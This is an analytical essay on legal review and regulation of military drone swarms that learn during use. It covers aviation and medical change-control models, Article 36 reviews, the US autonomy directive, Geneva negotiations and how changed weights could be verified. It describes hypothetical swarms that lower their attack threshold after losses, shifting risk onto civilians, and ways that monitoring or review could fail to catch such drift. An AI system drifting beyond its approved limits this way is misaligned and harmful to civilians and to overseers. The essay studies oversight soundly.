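The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. These terms correspond to offline and online learning. The FAA avoids the usual names because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.

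The FAA expects to apply its existing regulations to learned AI. A manufacturer has to show that the system does its job and that any failure has acceptably limited effects. The manufacturer may then record data in service and train a better version, but must assure the safety of every new version before releasing it. If that work takes six weeks, aircraft can receive a new version only about eight times a year, even if engineers retrain the model every night.

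Even this is harder than approving ordinary software. Aircraft engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement. They can't do so for a neural network, because nobody chose each of its thousands of weights for a stated reason. The agency therefore expects manufacturers to need new assurance methods and extensive stress tests.

The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of an AI system that keeps learning in use. The safety argument has to cover the learning itself, with checks built into either the learning process or the environment in which the system operates. The agency regards this as a research topic. It warns that a system may learn something false, or something true only in one place, and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The latter would require a system to qualify again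 at intervals, as pilots do, but the agency has not proposed how long the intervals should be.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending its machine learning guidance one technique at a time. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA covered supervised learning, set initial objectives for learning from unlabelled data, and postponed reinforcement learning. It asks developers for "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar data. It is hard to see how a developer could supply that evidence for learning that hasn't happened yet.

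EASA also limited where developers could use machine learning. Aircraft engineers grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The agency said it would not initially accept machine learning at level A or B, and would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a new edition that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. A policy can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay frozen, so the proposal is not an offer to approve learning in flight. The proposed regulations are further behind. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a first text on systems that assist people or work with them. According to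 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March and the agency had not yet answered them. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, also started with models that finish training before use.

American medical regulation comes closer to approving change in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

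The maker of software that finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, and promise that every version will find at least 94% of the nodules in a fixed set of test images, with false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans. A version that finds 95% of the nodules with 7% false alarms can go straight to hospitals, but one that finds 97% with 10% false alarms can't, and neither can one that also diagnoses broken ribs.

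### What weapons reviewers could borrow

Much of this would suit a swarm whose model changes only at a ground node. Engineers could number each version, test it against fixed cases and record what changed. A military could also write a change plan. The plan might allow retraining to recognise vehicles of an approved type under new camouflage, forbid new types of target, and require rejection of any version that mistakes more than one in 500 civilian vehicles for military ones. Approval would then be quick for the changes that enemy tactics most often force.

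EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect worsening performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A weapons reviewer could ask the same question, but a military would often be less able to answer it. A hospital can usually find out later whether a nodule detected by software was real, whereas a military often can't establish what a drone hit. A fixed test set would also go out of date faster than one for medical software, because an enemy tries to deceive the weapon's software.

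Reviewers can't judge whether an attack would be lawful from the software's safety score alone. Attacking a correctly identified tank may still be unlawful if the tank stands beside a crowded shelter.

Civil regulators also begin with uses in which failure does little damage. The FAA recommends gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before moving to passenger flights. A military could similarly start with online learning in the flight control of unarmed drones. But a good record there would be weak evidence about online learning in target selection, where a mistake can kill people.

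Finally, a civil manufacturer has to convince a separate regulator, whereas under Article 36 the state that wants the weapon reviews it, and no outside body has to agree.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit using the weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure for this review.

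In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote on its blog that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, but fewer than 20 were known to have formal mechanisms for reviewing whether new weapons are lawful. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires such reviews, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy, which is older than the treaty. Lawyers disagree about how far customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, imposes a similar duty.

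*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two US Army lawyers, lists three questions that American reviewers ask about a weapon. They ask whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle can pass even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it, because the soldier is responsible for choosing the target. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself. The legal scholar Boothby argued in 2018 that its review should therefore also consider whether the state can obey the rules on targeting when it uses the technology as planned. These rules require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

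Reviewers have no agreed standard for how reliably a machine must identify lawful targets. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected commanders to have a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, and at least two states have instructed their forces to have "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase is easy to express in software, since a network may not be right about 95% of the objects it scores at 0.95. Some lawyers propose that the machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator. A weapon that learns in use must still meet the standard after each change.

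The timing of the review matters as much as its content. The treaty names four stages for review, all at or before adoption, and many states review a weapon at several of them. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, cites Britain's practice of reviewing weapons at key procurement milestones. A review can also result in conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns.

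A weapon that has passed legal review can become "new" again. The ICRC considers a further review necessary when a modification alters the weapon's function. Britain, as Kwik notes, repeats the review after any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia does so for adaptations and modifications. Under a similar US Army rule, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects.

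These rules concern what the weapon does and how a military uses it, so the amount of altered code is a poor guide to whether it needs a new review. A drone with unchanged software may need one if commanders move it from open desert to a city. Pump Court Chambers, whose blog offers a barrister's services to arms developers, argues that a new class of target can also require one. But engineers could rewrite thousands of lines to save battery power without raising any new legal question. The threshold between these cases is unsettled, and gradual changes to weights are especially hard to classify. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before may never order a new review, even if a hundred small updates make the last version behave very differently from the first.

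### McFarland and Assaad's condition for repeated review

In a 2023 paper on weapons that learn *in situ*, McFarland and Assaad start from the plain meaning of Article 36, under which a review before deployment would have to cover everything legally significant that the weapon might learn. Reviewers would need to anticipate the events it could encounter, how its learning algorithm would respond to them, and whether each resulting behaviour was lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this is probably infeasible except for very tightly constrained systems. The number of possible histories calculated earlier supports their view.

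Many lawyers and military advisers have therefore proposed further reviews after deployment. This is consistent with treating a modified weapon as a new one. States wrote their rules on modified weapons for changes made by human engineers, but McFarland and Assaad see no obstacle to applying them when a weapon modifies itself.

But the proposal has a serious flaw if the later reviews examine changes only after they take effect. Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If a weapon learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, it may have fought for four days in a form that nobody had reviewed, and a finding that its behaviour was unlawful would come too late for anyone it had harmed.

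McFarland and Assaad's answer is that every review must look ahead to the next one. It has to cover the weapon's present behaviour and also whatever the weapon could reasonably learn in the meantime. In symbols that they don't use themselves:

*B* ∪ *R* ⊆ *L*

Here *B* is the set of things the weapon does now, *R* the set of things it could reasonably learn to do before the next review, and *L* the set of behaviours that are lawful in its planned use. The formula means that everything in *B* and *R* must also be in *L*. If each review satisfies this condition, the weapon never operates outside a current approval, and McFarland and Assaad conclude that the whole series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

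The time available for another legal review depends on how quickly learning can change the weapon. Suppose a drone attacks only objects that its software rates at 95% or above, and reviewers decide that its planned use would remain lawful with any limit down to 90%. If learning can lower the limit by at most one percentage point a day, the next review is due within five days. But if each update can lower it by 0.01 points and the drone makes 50 updates a second, the limit could fall to 90% in ten seconds, too fast for any lawyer to review the change.

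The engineers would have to slow the learning or cap the total change. A fixed floor at 90% would keep the limit within the approved range, however many updates the drone made. McFarland and Assaad expect that such constraints will usually be necessary. They cite advice to Pentagon planners that designers should build in, from an early stage, a mechanism that keeps the behaviour of the most adaptive systems predictable.

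Their condition also affects what a drone may do after losing its link. If reviewers approved five days of learning and can't reach the drone on the fifth, their approval no longer covers what the drone might learn next. It would have to freeze its weights or stop using force autonomously.

The condition is achievable because reviewers have to exclude only the lessons that are "reasonably" possible before the next review, not every conceivable one. That word is also the condition's weak point, because reviewers can judge what is reasonably possible only if they understand the learning process well. If the limit on learning is a fixed floor on one number, they can answer firmly. For a large network that retrains on whatever the enemy does, they may have little more than an estimate, and the enemy has an interest in making the network learn something they didn't expect.

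### Optimisation and modification

McFarland and Assaad don't think every learned change needs a new review. They distinguish optimisation, in which a system gets better at pursuing a fixed goal, from modification, which goes further. Their example of optimisation is a weapon tasked with locating and shooting targets, which learns to aim slightly ahead of moving targets to hit them more often. This improves the weapon's method without changing its task.

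A fixed goal is not enough, because a weapon can often pursue it more effectively by accepting more harm to civilians. McFarland and Assaad therefore count a learned improvement as optimisation for legal purposes only if it also doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. The weapon in their example must not learn to attack targets closer to civilians than its original review considered, even if doing so would destroy more targets. If learning raises the risk to civilians or creates a different type of risk, people must review the weapon again.

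Whether aiming ahead of a moving target passes review depends on the weapon's other functions, even if the change seems acceptable on its own. Suppose the original review relied on a check that no civilians were near the target's current position. A weapon that aims ahead shoots at the place where it expects the target to be, which may be outside a shop. If the weapon now checks that place for civilians, the new method may reduce the risk to them, because fewer shots miss. But if it still checks only the target's current position, the more accurate aim creates a risk that reviewers never considered. Reviewers would have to examine the aiming and the civilian check together to know which had happened.

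A swarm that lowers its threshold for attacking after losing drones is a clearer case. Suppose that out of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, the recognition software rates two as more than 95% likely to be enemy vehicles and fifteen as more than 85% likely. After several losses, the swarm learns to attack at 85% instead of 95%, because waiting for a better view exposes the drones to fire. Its goal is still to destroy enemy vehicles and lose few drones, and its score on that goal improves. But civilian vehicles are now more than seven times as likely to meet the threshold for an attack.

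Under McFarland and Assaad's test, the swarm would need a new review before it attacked at the lower threshold, unless an earlier review had found that threshold lawful. Reviewers would have to consider whether the state was still taking all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Losing fewer drones would be a military benefit, but the swarm would achieve it by shifting risk from the drones to people.

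The test works well here because the threshold is a single stored number that software can check. In a network that turns camera images directly into actions, there may be no such number. Small changes in many weights could make the swarm more likely to attack, and reviewers would notice only by comparing how it responds to civilian vehicles before and after the changes.

Changes elsewhere in the system can also raise the risk to civilians, even if the threshold stays the same. The navigation policy described earlier learned to keep its distance, which made the recognition software less accurate although nobody had altered that software. A rule that exempts "navigation learning" from review would miss this effect. McFarland and Assaad's test would cover it because the test depends on the risk to civilians, whichever component changed. Applying the test requires someone to measure that risk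 even after changes that look harmless.

A retrained model may need a review even if it makes fewer mistakes in total. For example, it might mistake fewer buses but more tractors for military vehicles. A careful reading of the test would still require a review in that case, because the nature of the risk would have changed even though the risk had fallen.

### Whether learning cancels the approval

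The ICRC took a stricter view in its 2019 post, saying that if a weapon changes how it functions by learning after activation, the review conducted beforehand would in effect become invalid upon deployment. The military would then be using a different system from the one reviewed. The ICRC also argued more generally that reviewers can't determine whether using a weapon would be lawful if they can't foresee its effects with reasonable certainty.

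Kwik considers the worry about immediate invalidity legitimate but often overstated, arguing that changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how an algorithm behaves. That is fair for many small updates to large networks, but the toy policy shows that it doesn't hold in general.

The ICRC's conclusion is strongest when the review covered only the weapon as it was at take-off. If reviewers also approved a limited range of learning, and a reliable safeguard keeps the weapon within that range, the approval doesn't lapse just because the model's weights change. McFarland and Assaad's condition describes the kind of review that would withstand the ICRC's objection. It is doubtful that any state could carry out such a review for a swarm that learns tactics.

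In 2021, Vestner and Rossi described another approach that they said was gaining support. The state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and openly accept that its tests were incomplete. Developers would verify the system continuously while it was running, report their findings and correct the system where necessary. Vestner and Rossi argue that this would also give commanders a means of control, without which they would be unlikely to entrust the system with anything important.

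Continuous verification would check the weapon under real conditions, which no test range fully reproduces. It is weaker at prevention, because it can miss the same errors as a run-time monitor and may reveal a mistaken identification only after the strike. It can therefore support a forward-looking review but would not replace one.

Boothby finds it legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognise civilians and other protected people more reliably, but he rejects learning that lets it loosen limits set in advance to reflect the law on targeting. For cases in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible results comply with the law. This standard would rule out lowering the attack threshold after losses if the threshold was one of the preset limits. A commander could not then treat the change as an ordinary improvement and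 send it for review afterwards.

Engineers could turn part of this into a one-way setting that lets the swarm raise its threshold from 95% to 97% but never lower it below 95%. If the recognition model also learns and becomes overconfident, however, it may give 96% to objects that it used to rate at 88%. The swarm would then attack vehicles that it would previously have left alone, even with the threshold still at 95%. A one-way setting therefore makes sense only if the model that produces the ratings stays fixed or passes new tests.

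### Review near the front

Legal review can also be too slow for retraining that happens entirely on the ground. The Lieber Institute article describes an exercise scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as targets. Engineers could update the software within hours. But the Army's National Security Law Division conducts the legal reviews centrally, and the article argues that a central office can't keep up when many units are modifying weapons at once.

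They propose letting lawyers in combat units make a first assessment, with final approval coming from higher up as the weapon matures. Headquarters could also approve a base system and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications. They also propose a central board that would fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them. They leave open when retraining on new enemy tactics should require another legal review.

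The tyre example shows why the answer can't always be "never". The update seems to restore an approved function, recognising tanks, but the model may learn to treat tyres themselves as a sign of a tank. Suppose the new version recognises 90% of the disguised tanks, up from 20%, but also mistakes 6% of lorries carrying tyres for tanks, up from 1%. Tests on tanks alone would show a large improvement and miss the added errors. A reviewer has to ask about the lorries too, because there may be many more of them than tanks in a farming district.

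The most practical of these ideas is probably to approve a base system and review only its modifications locally, which resembles the FDA's change plans. Headquarters could specify in advance which civilian vehicles every update must be tested on and how many mistakes it may make. A lawyer near the front would then check the results instead of devising a standard under fire. This would also reduce a weakness of local review, which is that the lawyer works for a commander who urgently wants the update.

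Good records would shorten the work further, though they would come too late for a policy that changes in flight. Pump Court Chambers recommends that developers keep version histories showing what each release changed and left unchanged, and attach evidence of compliance to every update. The advice also advertises the author's services, but reviewers would need those records under any of these proposals.

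### Problems that appear without any learning

The usual grounds for another review are a change in the weapon or in how a military uses it. Kwik argues that these miss a large class of failures. He imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because their software misreads a pattern on traditional local clothing. The error occurs only at a particular viewing angle, and careful tests had not found it. The software has contained the flaw from the start, so people learn something new about the weapon even though it hasn't changed.

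He proposes treating every review as provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after adoption, look for problems without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as soon as new evidence justified it. In the clothing case, they might forbid the drones in regions where people commonly wear such patterns. Because a formal review could still take longer than a month, he also wants commanders to track civilian harm during operations and act on it themselves. One platoon may treat a mistaken strike as an isolated accident, but several platoons that pool their reports can recognise that the drones are repeatedly misidentifying local people, even before anyone knows why.

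Kwik presents this as best practice, not as a duty under existing law. He acknowledges that it would be expensive and that the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a continuing obligation after adoption. Existing practice also falls short of what he proposes. He cites Hathaway and Khan, who studied the United States and found that assessments after strikes often have too few resources and incomplete data. Most evaluate whether the attack achieved its military aim, with little attention to civilians.

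Reviewers who use this method accept a first accident to prevent the next. That may be the best they can do about an error nobody could have foreseen. It is much harder to accept for a weapon deliberately designed to change, because its designers know in advance that unreviewed behaviour will appear. Learning in the field also makes past incidents less useful. If drones misread a clothing pattern last week and have retrained twice since, investigators first have to find out whether they still make the mistake, which may have disappeared in some drones and become worse in others.

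### A different weapon in every unit

McFarland and Assaad ask how reviewers could examine every version of an autonomous weapon if each unit learns from its own experience, since a force may soon contain as many versions as machines. If each review took two hours, reviewing 50 drones once would take 100 working hours. If the drones flew and learned every day, each round of reviews would be out of date long before it was finished.

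Reviewing a sample would be faster than reviewing every drone, but it can miss the one that had an unusual experience. If one drone out of 50 has learned something dangerous, a random sample of ten has a 20% chance of including it. Reviewers might do better to choose the drones with the most unusual histories, such as those that lost contact longest or survived an attack. They would still have to reach the drones during a war and bring enough experts to examine them.

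In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described research on systems that would report their own learning, so that users could see when another legal review might be necessary. A simple version might have every drone run 1,000 stored cases after each update and lock its weapon if it now chose to attack something that reviewers had marked as civilian. This could catch a lowered threshold for attack within minutes, but not a mistake about an object missing from the stored cases. Engineers would also have to keep the drones from memorizing the test cases.

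After each mission, a military could also discard what each drone had learned, keep only the recordings, and use them to train one new model on the ground for the whole swarm. Lawyers would then have one version to review. But the drones would still have differed from one another during the mission, when the armed ones could use force, so this helps only if their learning in flight stays within limits that an earlier review approved for all of them.

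## National and international rules

Each state reviews its own weapons, so it matters a great deal what its rules count as a change. The United States has published a detailed policy on autonomous weapons that covers changes after approval but was not written with online learning in mind. States have discussed these weapons internationally for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty.

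### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how American forces develop, test and use armed systems with autonomous functions. It binds the department's staff and commanders, but it is internal policy that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The 2023 edition has no clause specifically about weapons that learn in use, so they fall under its general rules.

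The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, so a person need not approve every attack. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, for example by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. If the swarm then learns in flight, the commander will have based that judgement on what they knew about an earlier version of its control policy.

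The directive also limits where and when a weapon may attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 edition added a geographic limit to the earlier time limit. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the area and time its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator, so a drone that has lost its communications link must stop.

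### When a changed weapon needs new approval

Outside a few exempt categories, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded for operational use. Under the 2023 edition, an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. Scharre considers this requirement one of the most consequential additions.

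It is unclear whether new weights count as a new algorithm. A developer could argue that the algorithm is the network's structure and the rule for updating it, which stay the same as the weights change. Under that reading, a swarm could learn for months without another approval, as long as its missions, targets and surroundings remained similar. A reviewer could reply that the weights are part of the algorithm because they determine what the weapon does. The reviewer's reading fits the purpose of the approval better, since officials approve a weapon for how it behaves.

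Officials could avoid the dispute by approving a range of learned changes in advance, as McFarland and Assaad propose for legal reviews. But the directive requires the new approvals before development and before fielding, and those stages exist only when people plan a modification. If a drone's learning takes it outside the approved range during a flight, the drone is already in use, so officials cannot approve the change before it is fielded.

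The directive's testing rules cover more changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. On a plain reading, this includes changes that a weapon makes to itself. The directive doesn't expressly require testing before the changed weapon's next use. Onboard learning, unlike retraining at a ground node, leaves no time for it.

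Testers must also look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between states. Suppose a drone can search, confirm a target, attack or return to base, and can attack only after confirming. If it learned to go directly from searching to attacking, that would be a new transition, and the U.S. Department of Defense might require new operational tests of the whole system. If it only lowered the confidence it needed to confirm a target, the change can expose many more civilian vehicles to attack without altering the list of permitted transitions.

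Other clauses encourage rapid change. Before fielding, the military must demonstrate that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. It must also be able to monitor changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use. These rules suit a model that people correct on the ground. Monitoring the data inputs would be especially important for a swarm that learns in flight, because it trains on them, but the monitors couldn't see them while the link was down.

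The directive's standard of proof is also flexible. Scharre points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, but the 2023 edition requires it to "provide sufficient confidence". The directive accepts some failures, as long as the risk of unintended attacks is acceptable. It gives no figure for acceptable risk, although it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

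The three officials would never review some learning swarms. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and under the 2023 wording any one of four officials may request a waiver. Such a need could easily arise in a war where drones are failing against new jamming, which is also when commanders would most want a swarm that adapts.

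### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

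The memorandum binds executive agencies, but private parties can't enforce it in court. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and for standard methods of testing AI used in national security. It also instructs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This instruction would plainly cover a supplier that sent a retrained recognition model to a swarm without permission.

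The same rule, read broadly, could restrict online learning. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary from September 2026, warns that opponents can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to create weaknesses in how a system adapts. The rule was probably written with suppliers and hackers in mind, and it doesn't mention misleading training data. But a swarm whose learning has no firm limits would give an adversary some of the power that the memorandum requires agencies to deny.

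Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new edition shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his concern that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary might cause such an attack by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked for answers by 26 June.

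Congress has considered its own rules for autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described draft Senate legislation and a House version that would direct the Pentagon to address many of the same issues but leave it more discretion. Neither was law at the time. The department could not waive or rewrite a statute on its own, as it can the directive, unless Congress gave it that power.

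A separate Pentagon instruction covers AI tools that help programmers write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. If such a tool suggested lowering the confidence a drone needs before attacking, a programmer would have to approve the new line of code. A learning algorithm could have the same effect by changing weights, and the reported provisions don't address that case. Extending the approval requirement to learned changes in targeting would cover it, but would also rule out learning targets in flight without human supervision.

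Military planning may be moving towards less direct human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine raises the possibility that future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two accounts can be consistent, because the official was describing current systems and the doctrine concerns the future. The doctrine matters for learning weapons because a person who only monitors has less opportunity to notice a change in a weapon's learned policy before it leads to an attack.

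### Negotiations in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but the draft is not binding.

The mission limits in the group's December 2025 draft would apply to a swarm whether or not it learns during use. The predictability requirement whose removal Human Rights Watch criticised may matter more for online learning, because a swarm could obey limits on area, duration and number of attacks and still choose its targets in a way nobody expected.

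Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reported that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. A definition determines which weapons a future instrument will cover, but not what those weapons may learn or when a state must retest them.

In a 2018 position paper for the expert group, China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One was "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. The other four were lethality, a complete absence of human control during the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the definition is very narrow and would exclude a swarm that learned new targets but could be stopped by a timer or an off switch.

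The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed the proposed approach.

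It instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The result in 2028 could therefore be a treaty or a set of political commitments. A protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and the consensus rule lets today's opponents block its adoption.

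*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed this compromise as a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots considered it the lowest common denominator. Both assessments have some basis, because the states accepted a deadline for producing an instrument but postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

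In October, 163 states supported a call in a United Nations General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Roughly 100 favoured binding rules in Geneva, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. A state can support negotiations without wanting a treaty, General Assembly resolutions of this type don't bind states, and the Assembly includes countries that are not parties to the convention.

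### How the positions apply to two swarms

Suppose two armed swarms both select their own targets. The first learns safer routes from its losses, but its recognition model and its confidence limit for attacks stay fixed. The second also updates the weights that determine what it recognises and attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Outlook India reports that the ICRC does not necessarily consider a system an autonomous weapon if it uses AI only for navigation. A swarm whose operator chose every target might therefore be exempt, but the navigation swarm would not be, because it selects its own targets even though its targeting software never changes.

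The navigation swarm might still be predictable enough to avoid the ICRC's proposed ban. Its users would have to show that learned routes didn't make its attacks unpredictable, for example by leading it to identify targets from too far away. The targeting swarm would probably fall under the ban unless strict limits on its learning allowed people to foresee what it would attack. Either swarm would be unlawful under the proposal if it directly targeted people, whether or not it learned.

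States that want a treaty could adopt the ICRC's approach, but supporting negotiations does not commit them to any one rule on learning. Some might accept a targeting model that changes between missions, once people have tested it, while others might want to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose targeting model changes after approval. Supporters of a treaty argue for acting soon because a rule will be harder to agree on once armed forces depend on the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press.

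Without a new treaty, both swarms remain subject to the existing law of war and to national reviews. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient. Opponents of new restrictions could also use two arguments from the White House memorandum, although it does not discuss the Geneva negotiations. The first is that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and the second is that rivals are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The claim about precision is plausible for a well-tested model, but it gives less support to the targeting swarm, because nobody can measure the precision of a version that doesn't exist yet.

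Under Directive 3000.09, the navigation swarm would need testing after changes to its software, but new senior approval only if the changes took it outside the approved scope. Learning to fly through a town instead of over open farmland might require that approval. The targeting swarm would leave its approved scope sooner, for example by attacking a new type of vehicle. Another country could have no comparable rule and let either swarm keep learning without further approval, so relying on national policy could produce very different safeguards for the same weapon.

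### What outsiders could verify

Even a clear international rule on learning would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count drones, examine their warheads and check whether they carry radios, but a change in the weights of a drone's neural network does not change how the drone looks.

A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how little investigators can learn from a drone's hardware. Outlook India, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that people had directed the drone to the petrol station and that its software then appeared to select a specific target. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage. Homeland Security News Wire reported that the drone had cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, which led Ukrainian air defence commanders to conclude that it was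 fully autonomous.

The missing antenna is evidence that nobody could control the drone at the end of its flight. It doesn't show whether the drone's weights had changed, and according to the commentary, the case was not an example of a weapon adapting to battlefield data. The drone's computer doesn't show this either, because the Swedish demonstration drone ran a fixed model on a computer from the same family, and civil researchers have trained a small network aboard a nano-drone with far less computing power.

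States could use cryptographic hashes to check whether a drone's weights have changed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A state could declare the hash of its approved weights without revealing the weights. If inspectors later calculated the same hash from the file in a drone's memory, they would know that the stored file had not changed.

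This would work best for a rule that prohibited any weight changes during a mission. It would be much less useful for a rule that allowed limited learning. Changing the toy policy's weight from 0.40 to either 0.41 or 0.55 would produce a different fingerprint, but the fingerprints wouldn't show which change had reversed the drone's decision. Inspectors would need to examine the weights or test the drone's behaviour, and few states would let a rival do either.

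A state could also load the approved file just before an inspection. To prevent this, inspectors would have to choose drones at random as they returned from missions, which a military at war is very unlikely to accept. Even then, they would never see the drones that did not return. A matching file would also be weak evidence if the drone had learned by changing a temporary copy of the weights that disappeared when the drone switched off.

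Outsiders could check whether a state has rules and uses them more easily than whether a given swarm has stayed within its limits. States could publish their criteria for reapproving a changed weapon, the number of modified weapons they have reviewed and the number of waivers they have granted. This information would show whether a state had any procedure for checking a swarm's compliance, though it would not prove that the swarm had complied. Publishing it would require more openness than is usual now. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through the review.

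According to Anews, procedural disagreements at the Geneva conference prevented states from reviewing how they were implementing the existing convention. An agreement on learning weapons would be harder for them, because they would have to examine software that they regard as secret.

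## Reconstructing decisions after the mission

Outsiders will rarely get to examine a swarm's weights, but the state that owns the swarm can. After a harmful attack, the state's investigators would try to replay the decision by loading the same software, giving it the same inputs and checking whether it attacks again. They can copy fixed software from any identical drone, but if the swarm learns in flight, they need the version the attacking drone was running when it made the decision, which may have existed for only a fraction of a second.

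### What a replay needs

Suppose one of the eight drones in the valley destroys a civilian lorry at 14:03. As in the earlier example, reviewers had approved attacks only at ratings of 95% or above, but the swarm lowered this limit after losing drones. The recognition model did not change. The surviving records show a limit of 95% at 14:00 and 85% at 14:06, with no entries between those times.

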